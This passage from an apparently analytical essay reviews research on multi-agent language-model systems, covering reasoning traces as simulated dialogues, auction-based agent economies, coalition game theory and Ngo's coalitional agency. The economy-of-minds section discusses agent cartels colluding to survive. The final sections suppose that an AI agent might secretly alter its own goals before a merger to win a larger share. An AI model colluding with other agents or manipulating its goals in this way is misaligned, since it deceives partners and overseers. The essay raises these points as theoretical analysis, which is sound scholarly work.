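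Kim and colleagues next trained some models on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. One group learned from written dialogues between two to four characters, and another from solutions in a single voice. Both sets covered the same problems and had correct answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen models trained on dialogue reached about 38% accuracy, and those trained on monologue reached 28%. The gap was wider with Llama-3.2-3B, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps. The Qwen model trained only with reinforcement learning eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogue.

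The two training sets probably differed in more than the number of voices. In the paper's example dialogue, one character takes a wrong turn and another starts to recalculate, while the example monologue goes straight to the solution and checks it. Such dialogues give a model examples of recovering from mistakes, which are useful in a game of trial and error. Separating the effect of these examples from the effect of multiple voices would require a third set of texts, in which a single voice makes mistakes and corrects them.

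### One voice or several

The inference from conversational text to several internal perspectives depends heavily on how the judging model labelled the traces. Its instructions defined a perspective shift as a transition to a different idea, viewpoint, assumption or approach, and counted expressions such as "Wait, that can't be right" as conflict of perspectives. A person who does long division alone, spots an error and tries again would satisfy both definitions. The labels therefore capture a real feature of the traces, but they count self-correction as disagreement by definition.

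Kim and colleagues checked the judge in two ways. First, they compared its counts with a human rater's, which agreed fairly well, and with another language model's, which agreed very well. This agreement is evidence that the labels can be applied consistently, but not that several perspectives exist. Second, they removed the speakers' names from 1,196 transcripts of human debates and had the judge estimate how many people were talking. Its estimates correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86, where 1 would be a perfect ranking), and it assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

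These debates all had two to eight speakers. The check therefore shows that the judge can separate voices when there are several, but not that it would find only one in the text of a single person who hesitates, objects and changes course. The judge did describe one DeepSeek-V3 trace as a single generalist perspective, so it doesn't always find several voices. But that trace had no self-correction, which makes it an easy case. Recordings of people solving problems aloud by themselves would be a much better control.

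Some of the researchers' evidence does not depend on reading the traces. When they amplified the surprise feature, the model activated a wider range of internal features related to personality and expertise, even after they adjusted for length. However, a language model had also categorized these features, and it labeled nearly two thirds of the 32,768 features as related to personality or expertise. A trace that tries more varied methods could therefore activate more of them without containing more simulated characters.

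Kim and colleagues define a society of thought more carefully than their title suggests, as text that simulates an exchange among perspectives. They take no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. They have a good case that such text is common in reasoning models and sometimes helps, but a much weaker one that separate agents produce it, because the voices share one network and none has a payoff of its own. The voices resemble the talking "sub-persons" of Minsky and Papert's unpublished draft more than the switches in the published theory. The part of the mechanism with the best experimental support is interrupting a line of thought that is going wrong, a job Minsky gave to the B-brain.

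### Measuring whether a group is more than its members

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, devised a test that uses only what agents do, which avoids the problem of labelling text. Groups of agents play a guessing game in which each agent proposes a whole number, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's guesses or the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

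Agents do poorly in this game when they all respond in the same way. Suppose the target is 60 and ten agents each guess 5, for a total of 50. If they all respond to "too low" by adding 2, the total rises to 70, and if they all then subtract 2, it falls back to 50. They do better if some agents change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl's test looks for synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. For example, if a lamp lights only when two coins match, you need to see both coins to tell whether the lamp is on, and seeing just one doesn't help at all. In the game, the test checks whether the group's future can be predicted better from the group as a whole than from its members separately.

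One version of the test uses mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let *V*ₜ be the group's error in round *t*, meaning its total minus the target, and let *X*ₖ,ₜ be agent *k*'s guess in that round, measured from an equal share of the target. The score is

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

The first term measures how well the group's present error predicts its next one. The second adds up how well each agent's guess alone predicts that next error. A positive score means the whole carries predictive information beyond the sum of its parts. A negative score is harder to interpret because, if ten agents behave alike, the sum counts the same information ten times, which can hide any synergy. Riedl therefore also used measures based on pairs and triplets of agents, and compared the scores with those from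 shuffled data, where the shuffling would have destroyed any coordination.

The main experiment used groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. The first condition gave the agents only the rules, the second gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl found signs of synergy in all three conditions, but the evidence comes from many groups taken together. On the formula above, a combined test over all groups was highly significant, while only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than chance would produce.

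The instruction to think about others had the clearest effect. The combined guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only in that condition, and the agents also settled into more distinct and stable roles. However, a third agent's guesses added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair, so the coordination was fairly simple. Riedl attributes it to the agents aligning with the common feedback, since they could not observe one another.

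Despite this coordination, success rates did not differ significantly across the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy (the information that agents share) predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better. Riedl used a single task and does not claim that a group would do better at it than one agent. Other models behaved differently in some respects. The small Llama-3.1-8B mostly failed to stop oscillating, and the reasoning model Qwen3 sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the other agents would do.

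The test could help to distinguish a connected group from a set of separate attempts, such as the independent answers in a vote. It cannot distinguish a society of mind from a coalition or a team, because it does not include payoffs. Riedl points out that synergy also arises in very simple systems and is not a sign of sophisticated thought. The test also would not settle the argument about Kim and colleagues' voices, because someone would first have to decide which words belonged to which voice.

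### An economy of minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from Harvard and MIT, adds payments. All its agents run on the same unchanging language model. The agents differ in their two instructions, one for when to act and one for what to do, and in their fixed bids and balances of virtual money.

At each step of a task, the agents whose conditions are met bid in an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the system if it is the first to act. The last agent receives the reward if the task succeeds. Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5, a verifier bids 7, and success pays 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 5, the executor pays 5 and receives 7, and the verifier pays 7 and receives 10, so all three make a profit. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 7 while the other two still gain. Repeated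 failure eventually bankrupts the verifier. The executor then no longer receives its 7 and starts to lose money, and eventually the planner does too.

Agents also pay rent, so one that never acts will run out of money. The system removes bankrupt agents and creates new ones by varying the instructions of the richest agents or amending those of failed ones. A new agent bids slightly more than its rivals the first time it is eligible, which guarantees it one trial, and its bid stays fixed afterwards. In experiments, fixed bids worked better than bids set by the language model or tied to wealth.

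In the mathematics experiment, the system started with planners, executors and verifiers restricted to short outputs, so that none could solve a whole problem alone. It trained on 100 problems of increasing difficulty. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on test problems rose from 15.9% to 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for one unrestricted agent. With Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 4.2% to 45.1%, compared with 44.3% for one unrestricted agent.

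The evidence that the economy beats a single agent at mathematics comes from its best run. Elsewhere in the paper, Qi and colleagues list 57.0% as the result of that run and give a mean of 43.9%, which is 8 percentage points below the single agent's 51.9%. The single agent's score is an officially reported figure, not one from their own experiment. Even the mean is a large improvement over the starting population.

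In financial research, the economy's mean score was higher than a single agent's, at 52.5% against 45.0%, although the test had only 20 questions. Qi and colleagues then removed parts of the system to test their effects. The mean fell to 48.0% without auctions, to 33.5% when the system did not vary the instructions of rich agents, and to 26.0% when it did not amend those of failed agents. Rewriting the instructions seems to have contributed more than the auctions. John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports that the populations had 10 to 17 agents and that the team plans to compare them with a stronger single model given an equal computing budget.

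### Whether payments make a coalition

The idea of a mind whose parts pay one another is older than language models. Eric Baum, whose work Qi and colleagues develop, described the mind as "a laissez-faire economy of idiots" in the title of a 1996 paper. Zhuge and colleagues later proposed societies of models whose members would learn to pay each other for services. Payment might turn such a society into a coalition, since each member would have a balance that could rise or fall independently of the society's overall result.

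An agent in the economy of minds acts when its condition is met and its fixed bid is the highest, not in order to be paid. It does not choose the bid and cannot hold out for a better price. The money affects which agents survive and reproduce. After training, the researchers switch off all payments and the agents keep working under the same rules, whereas members of a coalition would have no reason to continue without pay.

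By this test the economy is closer to Minsky's society than to a coalition. Its agents resemble his in having only local instructions and no view of the whole, although they are simple mainly because the researchers restricted them. The chain of payments is an important addition because it provides a procedure for working out which parts of a mind deserve credit for a success, which Minsky left unclear.

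Payments create a coalition, or something close to one, when agents adjust their behaviour to them. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents with access to different data keep their profits and learn from them how much to bid. Each agent therefore has its own payoff and may act differently when others change what they will pay. This self-interest is deliberate, since the designers chose profit as the training signal. The market gave more accurate results than a central program that assigned the work, at a similar cost.

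Self-interest of this kind makes collusion possible. Qi and colleagues analyse collusion mathematically for agents that can coordinate their bids and payments. Payments between members of a cartel cancel out, so the cartel's survival depends on what its members together receive from outside and pay to outsiders. Bankruptcy reliably removes a cartel only if the cartel loses money and any smaller group of its members that might remain would lose money too. A cartel that at least breaks even can persist, and may become a monopoly.

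## Coalitions: agents that keep their own goals

Whether a cartel survives in the economy of minds depends on what its members can earn together without the other agents. The game theory of coalitions starts from the same quantity and deals with three problems: calculating what each possible group could earn, deciding which groups should form, and finding a division of the proceeds that gives nobody a reason to leave. A team also has to solve the first two problems, but a bad division cannot break it up.

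### What a group can earn

The value of a coalition, *v*(*S*), is the total that the set of agents *S* can secure by working together. If A loses 2 by doing B a favour and B gains 5, *v* is 0 for either agent alone and 3 for the pair. A full description of *n* agents needs a value for every possible group, which means 2ⁿ − 1 values, or 7 for three agents and more than a million for twenty.

Listing a million group values by hand is impractical, so designers calculate them from a simpler description. Bullard's talk on collective AI systems, *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, describes one method, the coalitional skill game. Each agent has some skills, and each task has a reward and a list of required skills. A group can carry out a task only if its members together have all the required skills, and the group's value is the total reward of the tasks it can carry out. For example, if the only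 task is worth 10 and requires coding and testing, a coder and a tester have a value of 10 as a group, and each has a value of 0 alone.

Using a single number for each group assumes that its members can split the total any way they like, as they could with money. It also assumes that the total does not depend on what agents outside the group do, which is false when groups compete for the same customer.

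### Sorting the agents into groups

A single group of all the agents, called the grand coalition, can use every agent's resources. But Horling and Lesser point out that it takes effort to form and maintain, and is often impractical. The designer then has to choose a partition, which puts each agent in exactly one group.

Three agents can be partitioned into coalitions in only five ways, but ten can be partitioned in 115,975 ways and twenty in about 52 trillion. A computer checking a million partitions a second would need about 600 days for twenty agents and nearly 150,000 years for twenty-five.

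In the late 1990s, Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, worked out how much searching is needed to guarantee anything about the quality of the result. Their method first checks the grand coalition and every way of splitting the agents into two groups. For twenty agents, that is 524,288 partitions, about one in every hundred million of those possible. If no group has a negative value, the best of these is worth at least 1/*n* of the best partition overall. This is because the best partition contains at most *n* groups, so one of them must supply at least 1/*n* of its value, and the search has already checked that group paired with everyone else. A shorter search guarantees nothing, because a group it has not checked might be worth more than all the others together.

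A twentieth of the best possible total is a weak guarantee. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014) explains that checking one more partition, with every agent on its own, halves the factor. For twenty agents, it falls from twenty to ten, so they would be sure of a tenth of the best total. If time remains, the algorithm of Sandholm and colleagues continues and the guarantee improves.

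Shehory and Kraus (1998) reduced the problem by limiting group size. With at most three members to a group, twenty agents can form only 1,350 groups. As Horling and Lesser describe the method, the agents share the work of calculating each group's value, revise the values as they go, and form the most valuable groups. Every agent must know about all the others and all the tasks, and when a new task arrives, the agents may have to start again.

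Choosing the best group first can also go wrong. Suppose W and X are worth 9 together, X and Y 10, and Y and Z 9, and no other group is worth anything. A method that takes the best group first pairs X with Y and gets a total value of 10, while the best partition pairs W with X and Y with Z for a total of 18. Sometimes agents don't have time to search for a better grouping. Horling and Lesser also describe a sensor network by Soh and colleagues (2003) whose agents had to respond to moving targets in real time. An agent that needed help listed likely partners and negotiated with them one after another, with no guarantee of finding enough.

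Shehory and Kraus's agents are cooperative, so the problem is solved once they have formed groups. Self-interested agents must also agree on who gets what.

### Dividing 90

Suppose A and B can earn 60 together, A and C can earn 60 together, and all three can earn 90. B and C earn nothing as a pair, and no agent earns anything alone.

Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 that each agent should receive the average of what it adds, taken over all orders in which the group could assemble. If A arrives first, it adds nothing. If B then joins, the total rises to 60, and when C completes the group it rises by another 30. The six possible orders give these contributions:

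| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 20 | 20 |

For *n* agents, the Shapley value of agent *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of agents in *S*. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. The second is what *i* adds to them.

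Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, lists four properties that only this rule satisfies together: the shares add up to the group's total, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, an agent that never adds anything gets nothing, and an agent's share in two combined games is the sum of its shares in each. The number of orders to calculate grows quickly, reaching 40,320 for eight agents, but a random sample is usually enough. In Eslami's test with eight simulated agents and a total of 0.224 to divide, 3,000 random orders gave each share to within 0.005.

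A fair division is of little use if some agents can do better by leaving. The core is the set of divisions in which no subgroup could earn more on its own than its members receive. With shares of 50, 20 and 20, A and B together receive 70 but could earn only 60 on their own. The same is true of A and C, while B and C receive 40 but could earn nothing without A. The Shapley division is therefore in the core.

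Many other divisions do too, with B and C each receiving anything from 0 to 30 and A taking the rest. At one extreme all three get 30, and at the other A gets the whole 90. B and C might well call that unfair, but they have no better alternative, because neither can earn anything without A.

### A group worth 80 that cannot hold together

Now suppose that any two of the three agents can earn 60, that an agent alone earns nothing, and that all three together earn 80. Working as a group of three still produces the most. For the group to be stable, though, each pair must receive at least the 60 it could earn by leaving:

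*x*(A) + *x*(B) ≥ 60, *x*(A) + *x*(C) ≥ 60, *x*(B) + *x*(C) ≥ 60.

Adding these up counts every agent's share twice, so the shares must total at least half of 180, which is 90. The agents have only 80 to divide, so the core is empty. However they divide it, some pair can do better without the third agent.

If they split the 80 equally, for instance, each gets about 26.7, so A and B can leave and take 30 each. C, left with nothing, might offer B 35 to switch partners and keep 25. A can then win C over by offering 30. Whatever the arrangement, some pair can gain by making a new deal, and as long as the agents work in pairs they lose the extra 20 that the third would have added.

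A team would take the 80, because its members compare the totals, 80 against 60, and how they divide the money doesn't affect what they do. A team and a coalition can both find the best arrangement in this example, and both know exactly what it is worth. They act differently only because a coalition's members also compare their own shares with what they could get elsewhere. That comparison did no harm in the first example, because the core contained plenty of acceptable divisions.

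An operator can keep the three together without changing their motives. A bonus of 10 for completing the job as a group of three would raise the total to 90, and equal shares of 30 would then be just enough to keep any pair from leaving. Reducing what a pair gets by leaving would also work. If a pair that broke away lost at least 6.7 of its 60, an equal split of the 80 would be stable. A contract that all three sign before any offers arrive has the same effect if somebody enforces it.

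### Agents that duplicate one another's work

Shapley published a proof in 1971 that his division lies in the core of any game where an agent never adds less by joining a larger group. The division can also be stable when this condition fails. In the example with a total of 90, B adds 60 to A but only 30 to A and C together, and the division is still stable.

Eslami studies language-model agents under the opposite assumption, that each agent adds less as the group grows because agents with similar skills repeat one another's work. Eslami notes that the theorem does not apply in this case. Stability follows immediately if the agents' contributions add up, but Eslami leaves open whether the core can be non-empty in any other case.

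If a group of no agents is worth nothing and returns are diminishing, the amounts the agents could earn alone always add up to at least the value of the whole group. Each agent must receive at least what it could earn alone or it will leave, so the core is empty unless those amounts add up to exactly the group's value, which is the case Eslami had already settled. For example, suppose that each of two agents could produce a report worth 6 alone, and that a joint report is worth only 10 because their work overlaps. Keeping both agents would require 12.

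The empty core is less worrying if the customer needs only one report, because the two agents could not then leave together and earn 6. A coalition's value is a credible alternative only if the group could earn it elsewhere, which is doubtful for agents that one company calls up for a single task. The coalition model fits much better when the agents belong to different firms and have other customers.

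Most of Eslami's paper is about which agents to use, a question that a team would face too. Its proposed rule adds the most useful remaining agent as long as doing so produces a net gain. In a simulation with eight artificial agents and 500 tasks, the rule used about two agents per task and achieved 99.5% of the best possible result, while using all eight achieved 38.8%. The simulation used no language models, and its tasks favoured small groups. When Eslami gave certain pairs a bonus for working together, the rule's result fell to as little as 66% of the best. The three-agent examples show why, since every agent there is worth nothing alone and a rule that adds agents one at a time would never choose the first.

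### Learners that needed contracts

The theory assumes that agents can make an agreement and keep it. Agents that learn by trial and error have to learn to do this, and in early experiments they did not. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train small neural networks, each on its own reward, to play a chip-exchanging game.

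Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On every turn, a player either gives one of these chips to another player or throws it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and players who tie share it. If everyone throws their chips away, all three tie and get a third each. Two players who give each other their chips get half each and leave the third with nothing. But a player who gives first may get nothing back.

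The three learners soon stopped giving chips. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied another's moves, the learner being copied discovered that giving chips benefited it. Two learners could not become reliable partners by themselves, although one could respond to a partner that was already reliable.

Hughes and colleagues then let players propose contracts that named a partner and an action for each side. If two proposals matched, the game forced both players to comply. Two learners with this ability consistently beat a third without it. In a later version, players had six time steps to keep a promise and lost 1 point if they broke it. Early in training, players acted almost at random and kept breaking their promises, so they would have learned never to sign. To prevent this, the researchers made them sign now and then until they had learned to comply.

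When all three learners could sign contracts, their rewards became erratic as they competed for a place in the winning pair. A contract lets two players trust each other but doesn't determine which two will pair up. Coalition theory gives reason to expect this instability. Any pair can secure the whole prize of 1, a single player can secure nothing, and all three together still have only 1 to divide. They would need 1.5 for no pair to gain by leaving, so the core is empty, as it was with the 80.

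Such conflicts are not rare, at least in simple games. In 54% of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games, a third player with a fixed strategy could create a situation where the other two would both benefit from cooperating, but each had a reason not to. The networks were tiny by today's standards and started with no knowledge of promises or trade, so the experiment is better evidence about what self-interested learning lacks than about how current agents behave.

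### Games in which only the company matters

Language-model agents usually have no reward of their own, so researchers who want them to choose partners have to supply a basis for the choice. *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses predictability. Each agent prefers partners whose actions it has predicted correctly, and an algorithm then looks for a stable matching, in which no two agents would both rather work with each other than with their present partners. In the paper's programming tasks, a manager that reasoned more deeply about its engineers often predicted them less well. With GPT-3.5 on one benchmark, the manager correctly predicted 62.5% of the engineers in the first round with simpler reasoning and 50% with deeper reasoning, though some other models showed no such loss. The scheme helps agents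 collaborate smoothly, but it can pair an agent with a partner that is easy to predict and contributes little to the task.

In a hedonic game, each agent's preferences depend only on who else is in its coalition, and members cannot compensate one another with payments. The model suits agents that have no money, but it excludes payments, the most flexible way to persuade a member to stay.

A partition of agents into groups can be stable in several senses. It is Nash-stable if no agent would rather be alone or in another group, whether or not that group's members would accept it. It is individually stable if no agent can benefit from moving without making someone in the group it joins worse off. It is core-stable if no set of agents would all be better off forming their own group.

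In the game with a total of 80, whether the group of three is stable depends on the definition of stability. If every group has to split its earnings equally, each agent gets about 26.7 in the group of three, 30 in a pair and nothing alone. The group of three is Nash-stable, because an agent that left by itself would get nothing. But it is not core-stable, because two agents could leave together and get 30 each, which a test that considers only one departure at a time would miss.

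### Language models choosing their groups

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, from April 2026, applies this theory to six agents. Two run on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. Each agent has a score between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group's value is the average of the highest score any member has in each skill, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × *k*^1.3, where *k* is the number of members. Each member's payoff is the group's value divided by *k*.

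Such a game may have no stable partition. The paper gives an example with one strong and one weak agent. Alone, the strong agent would get 0.85 and the weak one 0.25, while together they would get about 0.32 each. The weak agent gets more by joining the strong one, which then gets more by leaving, so neither arrangement is Nash-stable.

The first theorem rules out such cases by assuming that any move that benefits the mover also raises the total value of all the groups. Since the total cannot rise forever, the moves must stop at a Nash-stable partition. The theorem also assumes that more skilled agents are never worth less to a group and that agents can tell unequal payoffs apart. An agent's error margin, ε, is the payoff difference above which it reliably picks the better group, and it must be less than half the smallest difference between unequal payoffs. In the experiment that smallest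 difference was about 0.08, so ε had to be below 0.04. The estimates were 0.14 for Claude, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama, so the guarantee does not cover these agents, as the paper acknowledges.

A second theorem replaces the guarantee with a probability. It assumes that agents decide independently and multiplies the chance that they answer consistently on all close decisions, the chance that they do so on all easy ones, and the chance that consistent agents reach a stable partition. With five close decisions and ten easy ones, the result is 0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90, or about 35%. The 0.90 comes from the experiment. Using the theoretical minimum of about 0.38 instead lowers the bound to roughly one in seven.

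In each run, the agents received a question and took turns deciding whether to change groups. The run ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. Repeated queries then established whether any agent would still prefer another group. There were 400 runs for each of six methods, including one that grouped the agents at random and left 28.3% of the partitions stable. The other methods included four ways of asking the agents for their preferences:

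| How the agents were asked | Stable partitions | Same answer when asked again | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 41.8% | 64% | 72% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% | 75% |
| Majority of several reasoned answers | 62.7% | 79% | 77% |
| With five set steps | 73.2% | 86% | 81% |

The five steps required each agent to list the members' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate each group's performance and coordination overhead, and state a preference based on its own expected value per head. Groups drawn from a single model were sometimes more stable than mixed ones (81.2% for Claude), but they answered fewer questions correctly. Stability fell from 82.3% in a population of four agents to 57.2% in a population of ten.

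These figures warrant some caution. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the same 73.2% and 58.4% for the same two methods, but for a set of games with 4, 8 and 16 agents. Two different sets of games would be very unlikely to produce the same two percentages to one decimal place.

A larger difficulty is that it is unclear what "stable" means here. Under the published scores and formula, each agent would get between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, less than 0.20 in any pair, and even less in larger groups. An agent that maximised its payoff would therefore always work alone, yet the average group had 2.1 members. The gap of more than 0.3 is well above the paper's estimated error margins, so the agents should have detected it.

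One of the paper's examples of success shows the same thing. A GPT-4 agent working alone joins two others because its mathematics complements their factual knowledge, and the groups settle soon afterwards. By the formula, the move lowers the agent's payoff from 0.57 to about 0.04. It also lowers the combined value of the groups involved from 0.93 to 0.11, so a good team member would not have moved either. Perhaps the formula overstates the burden of coordination and the agent's judgment was sensible. Either way, the percentages measure how often agents stopped asking to move, which is little evidence of whether their groups were worth staying in.

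### Whether the agents have preferences to act on

Coalition theory needs agents that rank the groups open to them and keep to that ranking. The evidence that language-model agents do so is mixed. When asked directly, they gave the same answer to a repeated question only 64% of the time, even at temperature zero, where a model picks its most likely words and should nearly always repeat itself. At temperature 1, where word choice is more random, even the five-step prompt produced only 51% agreement, and 41.5% of partitions were stable. In one run, an agent kept joining and leaving the same group, so anyone charging it a small fee per move could have taken its money indefinitely.

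*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* concludes that consistency matters more for stability than good judgment does. This is plausible, since an agent that always prefers the wrong group will stay in it, but the experiment cannot establish it. Across the five methods with data on preferences, more consistent agents also ranked the groups more accurately, and the two measures were too closely correlated for any analysis to separate their effects.

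Even perfectly consistent answers would not show whether the preferences are the agent's or the operator's, because the five-step prompt tells the agent to decide by its own value per head. If the operator told it to decide by the total for everyone, it might well act as a team member and answer just as consistently. Self-interest that the operator can remove by editing a sentence of the prompt is a weak foundation for a theory that treats each agent's goals as given.

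The theory is easier to justify where something outside the model fixes the payoffs. In the work of Hughes and colleagues, a reward shaped everything the agents learned, and an agent that trades for a company has an account that somebody checks. The trading agent's stated preferences among partners may vary from day to day, but the account shows whether it would have done better with other partners. If so, the company can replace the agent or change its instructions.

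Agents that make mistakes also need a larger margin of safety than the core guarantees. When A, B and C divide 90 into 50, 20 and 20, A and B together receive 10 more than they could earn as a pair, so leaving could look worthwhile to both only if they overestimated the pair's earnings by more than 10. If each agent receives 30, the division is still in the core, but A and B receive exactly what they could earn without C, so the smallest overestimate is enough to split the group.

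## Whether a coalition of sub-agents can be one agent

The coalitions described so far consist of separate agents, any of which could in principle leave. In March 2025 Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, proposed that a single intelligent agent is a coalition too. Under his theory of coalitional agency, an agent consists of sub-agents that compete and cooperate, each made up of smaller sub-agents, and so on. Ngo credits the broad idea to Minsky but departs from him by giving the parts goals, which they bargain over.

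The subdivision stops at sub-agents with very small tasks. One that picks up a cup has about a second to act, and Ngo is willing to describe it by three payoffs: 1 if it picks up the cup, 0 if it doesn't, and −10 if it knocks the cup over. Larger sub-agents are more like people. In an earlier post, *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo treats an agent's goals as sub-agents that understand their situation and look after their own interests. Even a simple sub-agent that secures influence early can keep it as the others become more intelligent, much as childhood goals still affect an adult. Ngo calls these ideas speculative.

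Bargaining among sub-agents might produce a single agent or only a truce. Economists have a standard account of what the combined agent would have to be like.

### Harsanyi's theorem

An agent maximises expected utility if it acts as though every outcome had a number, its utility, and it always chose the option with the highest average, counting each outcome in proportion to its probability. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what happens when such agents combine. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) gives the result in words: if the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group respects the members' unanimous preferences, the group's utility is a linear combination of theirs. For an outcome *o*,

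*U*(*o*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*o*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*o*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*o*),

where *u*ᵢ is member *i*'s utility and *w*ᵢ is its weight, apart from a constant that affects no choice.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives the weighted sum using a weak unanimity condition: the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. *Measure of Morality* (2025) also includes a stronger condition, that the group prefers a gamble that is better for some members and worse for none. This condition makes every weight positive.

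To see why the formula has to be a plain sum, suppose a coin toss decides between an outcome worth 0 to both members and one worth 10 to the first and 4 to the second. The toss is worth 5 and 2 on average. If a guaranteed outcome is also worth 5 and 2, both members are indifferent between it and the toss, so the group must be too. The group's utility for (5, 2) must therefore be halfway between its utilities for (0, 0) and (10, 4). Repeating this for other pairs of outcomes rules out any nonlinear term in the formula, such as a bonus for equality.

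The theorem assumes that the members agree about probabilities. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that a box contains a red ball and Bob is 90% sure that it contains a blue one. They can let the ball decide who gets a cake, Alice if it is red and Bob if it is blue, or they can toss a fair coin. Both prefer the ball, since each expects to win. A merged agent that gives them equal weight is indifferent, whatever it believes about the ball, because one of them gets a cake either way. Unequal weights could make it prefer the ball too, but it would then fail to share the members' preference about some other bet. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a general version: if the members have no belief in common, at least one of them gets a weight of zero. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a second unanimity condition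 and finds that a group can then respect everyone only if all the members share a single set of probabilities.

One solution is to drop the demand for unanimity in such cases. Philippe Mongin argued in 1997 that this demand is not compelling when people have different beliefs. Alice and Bob, for example, agree on the bet only because they disagree about the ball. Sub-agents that have learned from different experience will probably often disagree in this way.

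### Ten cakes for Alice and Bob

Ngo's objection to the weighted sum applies even when the agents' beliefs agree. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how many cakes they get, and value every cake equally. They have ten cakes and merge into one agent. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, every cake that goes to Alice instead of Bob adds 0.2 to the weighted sum, so the merged agent gives her all ten. If Bob has the larger weight, he gets all ten. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent between all ways of dividing the cakes.

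Alice and Bob would each reject one of the unequal versions. Ngo objects that the smallest incentive could sway the indifferent agent. An offer of one extra crumb would persuade it to give everything to Bob.

They might prefer a coin toss, which gives both a chance. But the expected utility of a toss is the average of its two results' utilities, so an agent that maximises expected utility can never prefer the toss to both results. To value the toss for its fairness, the merged agent would have to violate the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility. The axiom implies that if an agent is indifferent between two outcomes, swapping one for the other inside a gamble makes no difference to it. An agent that is indifferent between giving a cake to Alice and giving it to Bob should therefore also be indifferent between tossing a coin for it and giving it to Bob. Scott Garrabrant,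 whose work Ngo draws on, rejects the axiom for this reason, arguing that rational agents should be able to agree in advance to commit to values such as fairness.

Defenders of the weighted sum have a good answer to the cake case. If each extra cake is worth the same to Alice, she doesn't mind risk, and equal weights can leave her much better off. Suppose she and Bob each have 6 hours a day for baking. Each day, a cake for one of them takes one hour to make and a cake for the other takes two, and a coin flip decides whose are quicker. Working alone, each gets 6 cakes on a good day and 3 on a bad one, an average of 4.5. A merged agent with equal weights spends all 12 hours on the quicker cakes, so each person gets 12 cakes on half the days and none on the rest, an average of 6.

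The extreme divisions also disappear if each extra cake is worth less than the one before. If utility is the square root of the number of cakes, equal weights give Alice and Bob five each, and doubling Alice's weight gives her eight and Bob two. They can choose the weights by bargaining and then let the merged agent maximise the weighted sum of their utilities.

Ngo accepts this arithmetic but thinks the deal would fail with real agents. Each agent has a reason to misreport how hard it is to supply with cake, and to break the deal if it learns that it will get nothing from then on. An ally of Alice could also offer the merged agent cheap pies on the condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's resources to her.

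### Merging without trust

A more general argument for the weighted sum starts from the premise that two merging agents should not settle for one arrangement if another would be better for both. If gambles are allowed, the arrangements that cannot be improved in this way are those that maximise some weighted sum of the agents' utilities. The agents would have to bargain over the weights.

Ngo replies that agents often cannot merge into one agent, even when merging would benefit them. For example, a married couple might make more consistent decisions if one spouse made all of them while taking the other's interests fully into account. The other spouse would object, because nothing would keep the decision-maker from ignoring those interests later. So each keeps some power, and they accept that their decisions will sometimes clash.

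Artificial agents may have a solution that couples lack. Two of them could jointly build a successor, inspect its code as they build it, and then hand over all their resources to it. This works if each agent's goals are written as a utility function that the builders can copy and add up, but the goals of a trained neural network are not written this way. An agent could also change its own goals before the merger, for example so that it really is furious when it gets no cake, and then truthfully demand a larger share. The other agent might detect this by studying how its partner was trained. That depends on whether detecting such tricks is easier than inventing them, which nobody knows.

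### Procedures that reward honesty

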